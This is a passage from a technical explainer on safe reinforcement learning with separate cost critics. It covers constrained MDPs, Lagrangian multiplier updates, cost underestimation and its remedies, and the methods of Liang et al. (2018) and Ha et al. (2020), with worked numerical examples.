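# Safe reinforcement learning with a separate cost critic: the methods of Liang et al. (2018) and Ha et al. (2020)

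## What a cost limit is and why a second critic is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks where some errors do damage and should stay rare. A common approach is to record damage as a number separate from the reward and limit how much the finished behaviour may produce.

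*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha et al., 2020) trains Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, on real floors rather than in a simulator. A computer reads the robot's motor angles and tilt sensors about fifty times a second. The **state** consists of these readings and a short history of earlier ones. The computer then outputs an **action**, a set of target angles for the eight motors. The **policy**, π, assigns each action a probability in each state. Each action is followed by a **reward**, which here grows with the distance covered in the desired direction. Distance is a poor measure of how bad a fall is, because repeated falls can break the robot, and getting it back on its feet takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode.

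An action can lead to rewards many steps later, so the method uses the sum of future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The **discount factor** γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, a reward 100 steps ahead is counted at about 61 per cent of its full value. A **critic** is a learned function that predicts this discounted sum for a given action in a given state.

### A limit instead of a penalty

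Now add a second number to each step, the **cost** c. For the robot, let c be 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise. A policy then has two totals:

R(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

C(π) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

A **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy that

maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the **cost limit**, the largest expected cumulative cost that the designer will accept. Liang, Que and Modiano (2018), in *Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work with this definition and allow for several costs, each with its own limit. One of their illustrations is a wind turbine that should generate as much power as possible while long-term wear on its parts stays bounded.

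The limit applies to an average, so a policy that meets it may still fall five times in one session if it falls rarely enough in others. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Several are stricter, requiring the limit to hold with probability one or at every step. Ha and colleagues constrained the tilt of the robot's torso at each step, so the example used here, which counts falls, simplifies their setup.

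The older alternative is to train on r − w·c, the reward minus the cost multiplied by a fixed weight w that the designer picks in advance. In an invented example that ignores discounting, a robot with a fast gait earns 100 units of reward per session and falls 3 times on average, while with a careful gait it earns 70 and falls once. The limit is an average of 2 falls per session, so of these two gaits only the careful one is acceptable. A robot that stands still earns nothing and never falls.

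| Policy | Reward | Falls | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 20 | Score at w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gait | 100 | 3 | 70 | 40 | −140 |
| Careful gait | 70 | 1 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When w is below 15, the fast gait has the highest score, so training pushes toward a policy that breaks the limit. When w is above 70, the robot scores highest by not walking at all. The usable range depends on numbers that are unknown before training, and it also changes with the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward raises the lower threshold from 15 to 30, while a limit of 2 falls keeps the same meaning.

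Finding a suitable penalty weight can be hard, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) show in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while meeting extra requirements, each with its own penalty weight, and tried seven values per weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the only requirement was to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, every weight gave a policy that met it. When they added a second requirement, to stay off forbidden ground 99 per cent of the time, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and still did the task well. With a third requirement, on energy, none of the 343 combinations did. The grid was coarse and each combination got one training run, so a finer search might well have found more. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*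 (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a single weight: in one navigation task, none of eight values from 0.3 to 1000 cut violations without clearly lowering the return.

A fixed penalty can still work well. In simulations by Ha and colleagues, the best fixed weight led to fewer falls than their automatically adjusted one. But finding that weight takes repeated training, which is impractical on a real robot. The limit d can also be hard to set by intuition, as Roy and colleagues point out. They note that in some earlier experiments, researchers first trained without a constraint to see what costs were typical. To make the limit easier to choose, they use costs of 0 or 1, as with the falls above, so that it can be read as a rate of occurrence.

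### The Lagrangian and its alternating updates

The standard way to turn the limit into something a learning algorithm can optimise is the Lagrangian, a single expression that contains both the reward and the constraint:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

λ is the **multiplier**. The task is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is set, for each policy, to the non-negative value that minimises L. If a policy's cost is above d, increasing λ lowers L without limit, which rules the policy out. If its cost is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward.

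For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary reward r − λc. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this to treat the problem at fixed multipliers as an unconstrained one, which standard algorithms can solve. So λ has the same role as the penalty weight w, except that the method changes λ as it runs, in response to the cost.

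A **primal-dual method** does this by alternating between two steps. It first improves the policy for the current λ. It then estimates the new policy's cost, C(π), and raises λ if the cost is above d or lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is below d. The new multiplier is max(0, λ + β(C(π) − d)), where β is a step size. Updating λ this way is called **dual ascent**.

If the loop starts with λ = 10 and β = 3 for the two gaits, the fast gait scores higher and exceeds the limit by one fall, so λ rises to 13. The fast gait still scores higher, so λ rises to 16. Now the careful gait scores higher, with one fall fewer than the limit, so λ drops back to 13. After that, λ keeps alternating between 13 and 16, and the robot switches gait each time.

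That is partly because the robot in this example jumps between two finished gaits, whereas a real method changes its policy a little at a time. But it also happens because the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. If the robot chooses its gait by tossing a fair coin before each session, it falls twice on average, exactly at the limit, and earns 85, more than the careful gait alone. At λ = 15 the fast gait, the careful gait and every mixture of them score the same, so no fixed weight makes the best mixture score higher than all the other policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, argues in general that constrained problems may require randomised policies, and that solving the ordinary problem at the optimal multiplier can return a policy that does not solve the constrained one.

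The relative speed of the updates also matters, and the sources disagree about it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that convergence proofs for these methods rely on moving the multiplier more slowly than the policy. With a slow multiplier, training may pass through many policies over the limit before the penalty takes full effect. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a proof for a related problem that uses the same order and requires the critics to learn faster than both. The blog post instead recommends moving the policy more slowly than the multiplier, because only the slower of the two settled down in a one-state example. Such a small example is weak evidence about neural networks, but it suggests that the final policy need not be the one the theory predicts.

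### What a separate cost critic adds

A primal-dual method doesn't strictly need a critic for cost. It can update λ by having the robot walk for many sessions and comparing the average number of falls per session with d. But this average is a poor guide for updating the policy, because it doesn't show which of the thousands of actions in a session led to the falls.

The **cost critic**, Q_C(s, a), estimates the discounted future cost if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The **reward critic**, Q_R(s, a), does the same for reward. The policy update then favours actions with a high Q_R − λQ_C.

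Suppose the robot is leaning forward and can take a long stride or a short step. Q_R is 12 for the stride and 9 for the step, and Q_C is 0.4 and 0.1 expected falls. At λ = 5, Q_R − λQ_C is higher for the stride, at 10 compared with 8.5. Raising λ to 15 makes it higher for the step, at 7.5 compared with 6, without retraining either critic.

A single critic for the combined reward r − λc, trained at λ = 5, would learn the values 10 and 8.5. When λ moves to 15, both values are wrong, and the critic has to learn them again because it cannot recover the separate reward and cost from them. Two critics avoid this because of an identity that Wachi and colleagues state for value functions: for any given policy, if reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the values. Keeping the parts separate therefore loses no information. *Constrained Multi-Agent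 Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses one network with two outputs for the same reason, so that a new weight can "reweight two estimates that stay valid". Stooke and colleagues likewise keep separate estimators because λ may change quickly.

The reward and cost critics each make predictions for a particular policy. Those predictions stay valid when λ changes, but the new λ soon leads to a new policy, and then both critics have to be updated. A combined critic has to be updated for changes in λ as well as changes in the policy.

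The multiplier also magnifies the cost critic's errors. At λ = 15, an error of 0.1 falls shifts an action's score by 1.5 units, which is the entire difference between the stride and the step in the example. Some methods therefore limit what they use the critic for. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* uses predicted costs to train the policy, but adjusts the multiplier using the cost measured in real episodes.

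### On-policy, off-policy and offline

A cost critic can also learn from old data, and how old decides which of three names applies.

**On-policy** learning uses only data that the current policy generated, so each time the policy changes, the method discards its data and collects more. Liang et al. object that this makes dual ascent slow, because each adjustment of λ has to wait for a new batch, which was 50,000 samples in their experiments.

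**Off-policy** learning also uses data from earlier policies. A **replay buffer** stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. If the robot fell last week after taking a long stride from a forward lean, that transition still describes how the robot moves, whichever policy chose the stride. The critic combines the recorded cost with its own estimate of the cost the current policy would incur from the next state onwards, so it can use one transition in many updates.

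**Offline** learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. Off-policy learning also reuses old data, but it usually keeps collecting more and depends on doing so. If an off-policy method's critic underestimates the danger of an action that is rare in the buffer, the policy will start to choose that action, the robot will fall, and the fall will enter the buffer and correct the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the estimate is never corrected this way. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that off-policy methods typically fail on fixed data alone and often need a growing supply of new samples.

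Liang et al. (2018) and Ha et al. (2020) both train their cost critics off-policy while they keep collecting data. In Liang et al., the critics learn from the replay buffer to find a good multiplier, while the policy learns on-policy from fresh batches. Liang et al. describe solving for the multiplier "offline", by which they mean computing it from stored data partway through a run that then continues. In Ha et al., the networks update while the robot walks, and every step adds to the buffer.

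Both papers build on much older theory. When Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* appeared in 1999, linear programming could exactly solve problems with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, but it does not scale to a robot with continuous joint angles. Methods for such problems came with advances in policy search. Liang and colleagues compare their method with two of these, a 2015 primal-dual method by Chow and colleagues and constrained policy optimization, published by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, which computes the multiplier from scratch at every iteration. Both used only on-policy data. In 2018, Liang and colleagues used stored data to choose the multiplier, and two years later Ha and colleagues ran a safety critic on a physical robot.

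Xu and colleagues cite the two papers together as examples of training an additional cost critic to estimate the value of cumulative cost. The papers share that component, but Liang et al. constrain a cumulative cost while Ha et al. constrain the robot's tilt at each step, and neither attempts offline learning. Xu and colleagues cite them when describing what they call a naïve approach to the offline problem, which adds such a critic to an existing offline method and keeps the policy close to the data. They argue that this approach produces policies that are either unsafe or needlessly poor.

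## Defining the cost and training a critic to predict it

A cost critic learns to predict the cost recorded at each step, which the designer must define before training starts. The simplest choice is a binary cost, 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise. Much of the research uses simulated tasks from Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, where costs usually take this form. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal or push a box, and it incurs a cost for entering a hazard or hitting an obstacle. In Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks, a simulated body runs forward, and each step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1.

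A graded cost also records how bad a step was. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses speed as the cost in its running tasks, and Ha and colleagues constrained their walking robot's tilt, which is graded too. The critic can then learn from costs recorded long before the robot falls. But a limit on summed speed or tilt is harder to interpret than a limit on the number of falls, and the designer has to decide whether ten degrees of tilt is twice as bad as five.

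Nonzero binary costs are often rare, which makes them hard to learn from. If a robot falls once in 10,000 steps, a training batch of 256 stored transitions will usually contain no falls. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, partly compensate by drawing a quarter of each batch from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest costs.

### Costs learned from human judgements

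Some harms, such as harmful answers from language models, have no sensor to detect them. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) addressed these answers by learning a cost from people's comparisons of answers and from labels marking answers as safe or unsafe, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026).

Li and colleagues apply the same kind of data to control tasks, and they infer the limit as well as the cost. Annotators compare two recorded episodes and pick the safer one. The model predicts each episode's total cost, Ĉ, and computes the probability that people prefer episode 1 as σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for learning from comparisons. If the predicted costs are 1 and 3, episode 1 has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Li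 and colleagues treat a safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that is exactly at the limit and has a fixed cost of zero.

Such a model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine episodes have a true cost of 1 and a tenth, in which one collision led to several more, has a cost of 41, so the average is 5. If the model predicts 1 for each of the nine and 3 for the tenth, it ranks them correctly and, with a limit of 2, also correctly labels which episodes exceed the limit. But its predicted average is 1.2, so a policy that breaks the limit appears to meet it. Li and colleagues argue that this is common, because one accident often leads to others, which gives real costs a long upper tail.

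Li and colleagues' remedy, a "dead zone", trains the model to predict costs for unsafe episodes that exceed the limit by a margin δ. They prove that this gives every unsafe episode a higher predicted cost than training without the margin would, given the same starting point and learning rate. The proof doesn't show that the predicted costs end up at the right level, and that level can't be determined from the labels, which don't record how much worse the bad episode was. They report better safety and reward than competing methods in benchmark tests.

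### Why a limit of zero still permits violations

If the cost is binary and no violation is acceptable, the obvious limit is zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested this in Safety Gym with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual method that also learns on-policy. Both methods brought the average cost per episode down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither eliminated violations with a limit of zero, even after training had converged.

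He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. With a limit of −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, because CPO optimizes only for the constraint when the limit is unreachable. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

A binary cost stays at zero until the robot reaches a hazard, so it doesn't reflect how close the robot is getting. He et al. also tried a cost that penalizes the robot for every step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard. With this cost, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero violations but got little reward.

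Since no hand-made cost suited both algorithms, AutoCost searches for one. It adds the output of a 41-parameter neural network to the original cost. The search starts with 50 random networks, trains both algorithms with each, keeps the 10% with the fewest violations, and mutates them to produce the next generation. Seven generations of 50 would take 700 training runs. The selected network assigns a cost to the area just outside each hazard, which in effect creates a safety margin.

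With this added cost, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero violations in four combinations of task and obstacle, three of which the search had not used. They also did so with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, and CPO learned nothing useful with or without the added cost. The added cost also reduced reward. The largest of four hand-set margins eliminated violations too, but gave much less reward than the cost found by the search.

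Neither algorithm ever brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero, but the remaining cost now came from the margin instead of the hazard. A designer who wants no violations therefore has to start assigning cost before a violation happens.

### Putting the limit in the critic's units

A cost limit usually applies to a whole episode. Tetteh and Fleming use a common setting, a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps. They note that the critics train on discounted costs, whereas evaluation adds up undiscounted costs, so the critics' predictions and the evaluation totals are on different scales.

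A cost of 25 per 1,000 steps is 0.025 a step. A critic with a discount factor of 0.99 gives the coming steps weights of 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. For a policy exactly at the limit, it should therefore predict 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. In general, for an episode of H steps,

limit for the critic = (d / H) × 1 / (1 − γ).

If a program compares the critic's prediction with 25 instead, it allows a cost of 0.25 per step, or 250 per episode, which is ten times the intended limit. The training curves may look normal because the predicted cost stays below 25.

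The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. If all 25 violations happen in the first 25 steps, their discounted total from the start is about 22. If they happen in the 25 steps starting at step 500, it is about 0.15. Averaging the critic's predictions over states from the whole episode reduces this dependence on timing. Wu and colleagues update their multiplier from such an average over a batch from the replay buffer.

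*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids the conversion by adjusting the multiplier using the total costs of real episodes, which are already in the same units as the limit.

### One update of the critic

To update the critic, the program draws a transition (s, a, c, s′) from the replay buffer. The current policy then chooses an action a′ for the next state, s′, and the program computes a target,

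y = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

the recorded cost plus the discounted prediction for everything after it. It then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error (Q_C(s, a) − y)². If the episode really ended at this step, as it might with a fall, the target is just c. If only a time limit stopped it, Tetteh and Fleming keep the prediction in the target, since the robot could have gone on.

The action a′ comes from the policy because the critic should predict the cost of what the robot will do. Q-learning, a standard method for reward, instead uses the action with the highest predicted value. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, point out that this makes no sense for cost, because the policy is not trying to maximise it. They average over the policy's actions instead.

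Suppose the robot goes from upright to leaning, then to tipping, then to the floor. Only the last transition has a cost, of 1, and the episode ends there. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0.9, all predictions start at zero, and each update moves a prediction all the way to its target. Each round updates the predictions for all three transitions using the predictions from the previous round.

| Transition | Cost | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
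|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright to leaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Leaning to tipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tipping to floor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1 only the last step gets a non-zero target. In round 2 the leaning state gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and in round 3 the upright state gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The predicted cost moves back one step per round, so the critic learns to predict a fall two steps before it happens.

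Now suppose a leaning robot can also take a short step that restores its balance at no future cost, and the current policy does this three times out of four. The target for the upright state becomes 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0), or about 0.20. The stored transition from upright to leaning is unchanged, but the prediction now reflects the better policy.

The prediction inside the target comes from a **target network**, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. Without it, each update to the critic would also shift the target, and errors could compound. After every update, Tetteh and Fleming move the copy's weights 0.5 per cent of the way toward the critic's. If the critic stopped changing, the copy would need about 138 updates to close half the gap. This delay is one reason a critic that starts near zero can underestimate the cost early in training.

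### Why the critic predicts too little cost

A more persistent error comes from how the policy uses the critic. When the multiplier is above zero, training moves the policy toward actions with low predicted cost. Some of these actions are safe, but others are unsafe actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so the action that looks safer has an average prediction of 9. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages almost exactly 8. Choosing the lowest prediction thus turns errors that cancel out on average into a consistent underestimate, which enters the targets for earlier states and spreads back along the chain.

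Combining several cost critics can reduce underestimation or make it worse. Suppose an action's true cost is 10, two critics predict 8 and 12, and the limit in the critics' units is 9. The action should fail, but it passes if the program uses the lower prediction instead of the higher one. Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower prediction to avoid overestimating reward. Copying that code for the cost critics makes the underestimation worse.

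Errors in cost also matter in a way that errors in reward often don't, because the cost is compared with a limit. If the reward critic overestimates every action by 5, the policy still prefers the same actions. But if the true cost is 9.5, the limit is 9 and the cost critic predicts 8.5, dual ascent lowers the multiplier when it should raise it. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason primal-dual methods are so sensitive to small errors in cost.

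They measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm. On two tasks, they compared the critic's predictions with the discounted costs of 100 real episodes and found severe underestimation and frequent constraint violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) likewise attributes the poor safety of off-policy primal-dual methods to underestimated costs. Underestimation also occurs without old data. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for CPO, which is on-policy, and for the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Both methods underestimated cost throughout training.

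Zhang and Guo worry that the cost critic will overestimate costs. They add a term that pulls its predictions toward zero, and they cap those predictions at the limit when using them to scale the reward, so that high predicted costs don't stop the robot from exploring. With the cap, an action at the start of an episode gets the same reward scaling whether its predicted cost equals the limit or is four times as high. Given what Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues measured, pulling predictions toward zero seems more likely to worsen the usual underestimation than to correct an error.

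### Raising the estimate

Wu and colleagues' method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It uses

mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation.

If the critics predict costs of 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. With the usual setting of k = 0.5, the estimate is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. The critics' predictions tend to be close together where there was plenty of training data, so the added margin is small there.

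CAL also changes the penalty weight to the multiplier plus a coefficient times the gap between predicted cost and the limit. If the multiplier and coefficient are both 10, a predicted cost 0.5 over the limit immediately raises the weight to 15, and one 0.5 under lowers it to 5. This keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so new data accumulate around one policy, the critics' predictions move closer together, and the margin shrinks. With k = 0, CAL violated its limits far more often, and in two of the navigation tasks it never settled on a policy that met them. Without the change to the penalty, performance swung widely.

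Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform that updated its bidding policy once a week. The policy had to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each one's target return. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 on a normalised scale, against 96 for the best of four other methods. It still missed 17 per cent of the return targets, but the others missed between 19.5 and 23 per cent. The improvement is clear, but the test can't show how much of it came from the cautious critics rather than the rest of CAL.

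Critics can disagree because they lack data, but costs can also vary by chance even when data are plentiful. The average cost doesn't show this variation. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, well under a limit of 25, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 100. This average over the worst cases is called **conditional value at risk** (CVaR).

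Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), published in 2021, constrains CVaR instead of the average. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, describes WCSAC's cost critic as predicting a mean and a variance and treating the future cost as normally distributed. For the worst tenth of a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. In Tetteh and Fleming's example the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives about 63. This estimate is high enough to reject the policy but well below the true CVaR of 100, because the costs are far from normally distributed.

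Keswani and colleagues' method, Safe Langevin SAC, doesn't assume a shape for the cost distribution. Its critic predicts quantiles, such as the cost that 95 per cent of outcomes stay below, and averages those in the upper tail. On a simulated four-legged runner with a cost limit of 25, it achieved a reward of 3,104 at an average cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 at a cost of 10.6 for WCSAC. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, both methods had zero cost and nearly equal reward. Keswani and colleagues report that theirs had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks. It also trains its reward critics differently, so the cost critic may not account for all of the improvement.

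Other tests give less reason to think that predicting the tail is what matters. Tetteh and Fleming measured the cost of the worst tenth of episodes directly and found that WCSAC kept it under the limit on two of four running tasks. Their own quantile-based method produced safe policies on two running tasks even when it penalised the average cost instead of the tail. In a navigation task crowded with hazards, penalising the tail more heavily drove the reward toward zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above 130, more than five times the limit. Those navigation runs used one random seed each. Baseline results also vary widely between papers. On HalfCheetah, with the same limit of 25, SAC-Lagrangian has an average cost of 7 in Keswani and colleagues' results and 308 in Tetteh and Fleming's.

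A tail estimate doesn't remove the underestimation bias either. The critic learns its quantiles from its own predictions for later states, and the policy can favour actions whose tail the critic underestimates. Wu and colleagues found that learning a variance this way was less stable than measuring the disagreement between several critics, and suggest this is one reason WCSAC did worse than CAL in their tests.

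Gao and colleagues' method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), raises the cost estimate only near states known to be unsafe. It stores the unsafe states that the previous policy ran into and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′), where c_I measures the resemblance and β sets its weight. A stored state contributes 1 to the resemblance score if the new state is identical, but only 0.09 if it is 0.1 away. The program raises β when the critic predicts less than the cost of real episodes and lowers it when the critic predicts more. A further factor shrinks β over time so that the critic can converge on the real cost.

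Gao and colleagues report that MICE had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with, at similar reward. Like AutoCost, MICE adds cost around hazards, but it does so within a single training run and later removes the extra cost. It can't add cost for a danger the robot has not yet met, so the first violation of each kind still has to happen.

### What excess caution costs

All these remedies can overshoot. In the earlier example of two gaits, the best mixture under a limit of 2 falls earned 85. If the critic overestimates by half a fall, the method settles on a mixture with only 1.5 actual falls, which earns 77.5. If it underestimates by half a fall, the robot earns 92.5 but breaks the limit with 2.5 falls.

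In CAL's experiments, a larger k generally lowered cost, but too large a k also reduced reward. Wu and colleagues found that CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations than cautious critics alone with a much larger k, so steadying the policy let them use a smaller margin.

While the robot keeps collecting data, overestimates of cost can also last longer than underestimates. New violations correct an underestimate, but if the critic overestimates an action's cost, the policy avoids that action, and the buffer receives few new transitions that could show it was safe.

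## Setting the penalty from stored data: Liang et al. (2018)

Liang and colleagues use a cost critic only to estimate a good value of the multiplier λ early in training. They wanted to speed up dual ascent. In the plain primal-dual method, which they credit to Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), λ changes only once per batch of fresh data.

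They use batches of 50,000 steps and a step size of 0.1 for λ. Suppose the right value of λ is 5, training starts with λ at 0, and the policy's expected cost is 1 above the limit. Each batch then raises λ by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so λ takes 50 batches, or 2.5 million steps, to reach 5. In practice it takes longer, because the policy's cost falls as λ rises, which makes the increases smaller. If the excess averages 0.5, λ takes 100 batches to reach 5.

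Updating λ several times from the same batch wouldn't help. The measured cost stays the same until the policy changes, so ten updates with a step size of 0.1 amount to one update with a step size of 1.

Large steps are risky because λ can rise much faster than it can fall. In Liang and colleagues' task, the cost limit is 0.2 and cost is never negative, so cost can be at most 0.2 below the limit. With a step size of 0.1, each batch lowers λ by at most 0.02. If λ overshoots by 1, it needs at least 50 batches to come back down, and the policy is too cautious in the meantime. Liang and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for the plain method and found 0.1 worked best.

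Starting with a high λ causes the same trouble. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) started λ at 1,000 instead of 0 in two simple tasks. The policies met the limit but could lose much of their reward. In one task, the limit was 0.1 and the step size was 0.01, so λ could fall by at most 0.001 per update and would have needed at least a million updates to reach zero.

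### The outer loop

The method of Liang and colleagues, Accelerated Primal-Dual Policy Optimization (APDO), repeats the following steps. One pass through them is an epoch.

1. Run the current policy for 50,000 steps.
2. Add every transition (s, a, r, c, s′) to the replay buffer.
3. Update the policy using this batch and the current λ.
4. Update λ by dual ascent, using the cost measured in this batch.
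5. In epoch K_adj only, train a separate estimate of the multiplier, λ_OFF, on the replay buffer, and replace λ with it.

Step 3 uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method. TRPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update.

Without step 5, the algorithm is the plain primal-dual method. Step 5 happens once, and its new value overwrites the small change step 4 just made. Dual ascent then continues from the new value.

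In the main experiment, K_adj is 5. The pseudocode counts epochs from 0, so by epoch 5 the buffer holds six batches, or 300,000 transitions. It has room for a million, so it still contains every transition the agent has collected.

### The inner loop that estimates λ

The right λ depends on how the policy would respond to it, which a fixed batch can't show. Liang and colleagues therefore run a second, complete primal-dual method inside the first, with its own policy, critics and λ. They base the inner method on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm whose policy, μ(s), outputs a single action for each state instead of a probability distribution over actions.

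Each update draws 64 transitions from the buffer and computes two targets for each one:

y = r + γ Q_R′(s′, μ′(s′))

z = c + γ Q_C′(s′, μ′(s′))

Q_R′, Q_C′ and μ′ are target networks, the slowly changing copies described in the previous section. The program moves the reward critic toward y and the cost critic toward z.

The program then changes the policy to increase the average of

Q_R(s, μ(s)) − λ Q_C(s, μ(s))

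over the 64 states. Both critics are smooth functions of the action, so the program can calculate which small shift in each action would raise this score. It adjusts the policy's weights to produce that shift.

Finally it updates the inner multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.01 × (average of Q_C(s, μ(s)) − d)).

If the average predicted cost is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2, each update raises λ by 0.003. At that rate, λ would reach 5 after about 1,700 of the inner loop's 500,000 updates, compared with 2.5 million steps in the example of ordinary dual ascent.

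The inner loop also reuses each transition many times. It samples 32 million transitions in total, so if the buffer holds 300,000, it samples each one about 107 times on average. TRPO uses each transition in only one policy update.

Frequent updates from old data can make λ unstable. In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues updated λ very often from large samples that included data from earlier policies, and found that it overshot badly and did not settle easily. They therefore updated it only from fresh data. Liang and colleagues note that algorithms like DDPG are usually unstable, and they set λ_OFF to the average of all the values the inner λ took during training.

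Averaging λ smooths out its swings, but it also includes values from before the critics had learned anything. If λ climbs steadily from 0 to 5 during the first 100,000 of 500,000 updates and then stays at 5, the average is 4.5. An average over the last half of the updates would be 5.

When the inner loop finishes, APDO keeps λ_OFF and discards the DDPG policy. TRPO doesn't use the cost critic Q_C, which exists only in the inner loop, so errors in the critic can affect the final policy only through λ_OFF.

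A multiplier found by one algorithm can be useful to another because, at the best policy, λ is the extra reward gained per unit of extra cost allowed. In the earlier example of two gaits, raising the limit from 1 fall to 3 raises the best achievable reward from 70 to 100, or 15 per extra fall, which was also the right multiplier. That rate depends on the task more than on the algorithm. But only the TRPO policy can randomise, so TRPO and DDPG don't search exactly the same policies, and the best λ may differ somewhat between them.

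### Whether the inner loop collects new data

Liang and colleagues write that the inner loop uses only data already in the replay buffer, but their pseudocode for it also collects new data. At every step, the agent picks an action, adds random noise for exploration, executes the action and stores the result before drawing a batch. DDPG normally runs this way, so they may have adapted the standard listing without removing those lines.

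If the program executed an action before each update, 500,000 updates would take 500,000 extra steps, the same number as in ten batches of the outer loop. Those steps would also be risky, because the inner policy starts out untrained and its actions include deliberate noise.

If the program used only stored data, it saved those steps but had to learn offline, with no new data to correct a wrong cost estimate for an action that is rare in the buffer. But the buffer contains data from several recent policies, which helps the program estimate costs for actions close to the ones those policies took. Liang and colleagues accept that λ_OFF could be biased and treat it as a starting point for fine-tuning with new data.

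### Cost from the start versus average cost

The cost limit applies to a whole episode, so it bounds the expected cost from the start state. But the inner loop compares the limit with the average of Q_C over states drawn from the buffer, which come from every stage of an episode. This average can be higher or lower than the expected cost from the start state, as two invented ten-step episodes show.

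| Cost in a ten-step episode | Discount factor | Future cost from the start | Average future cost over the ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 at every step | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 1 at the last step only | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

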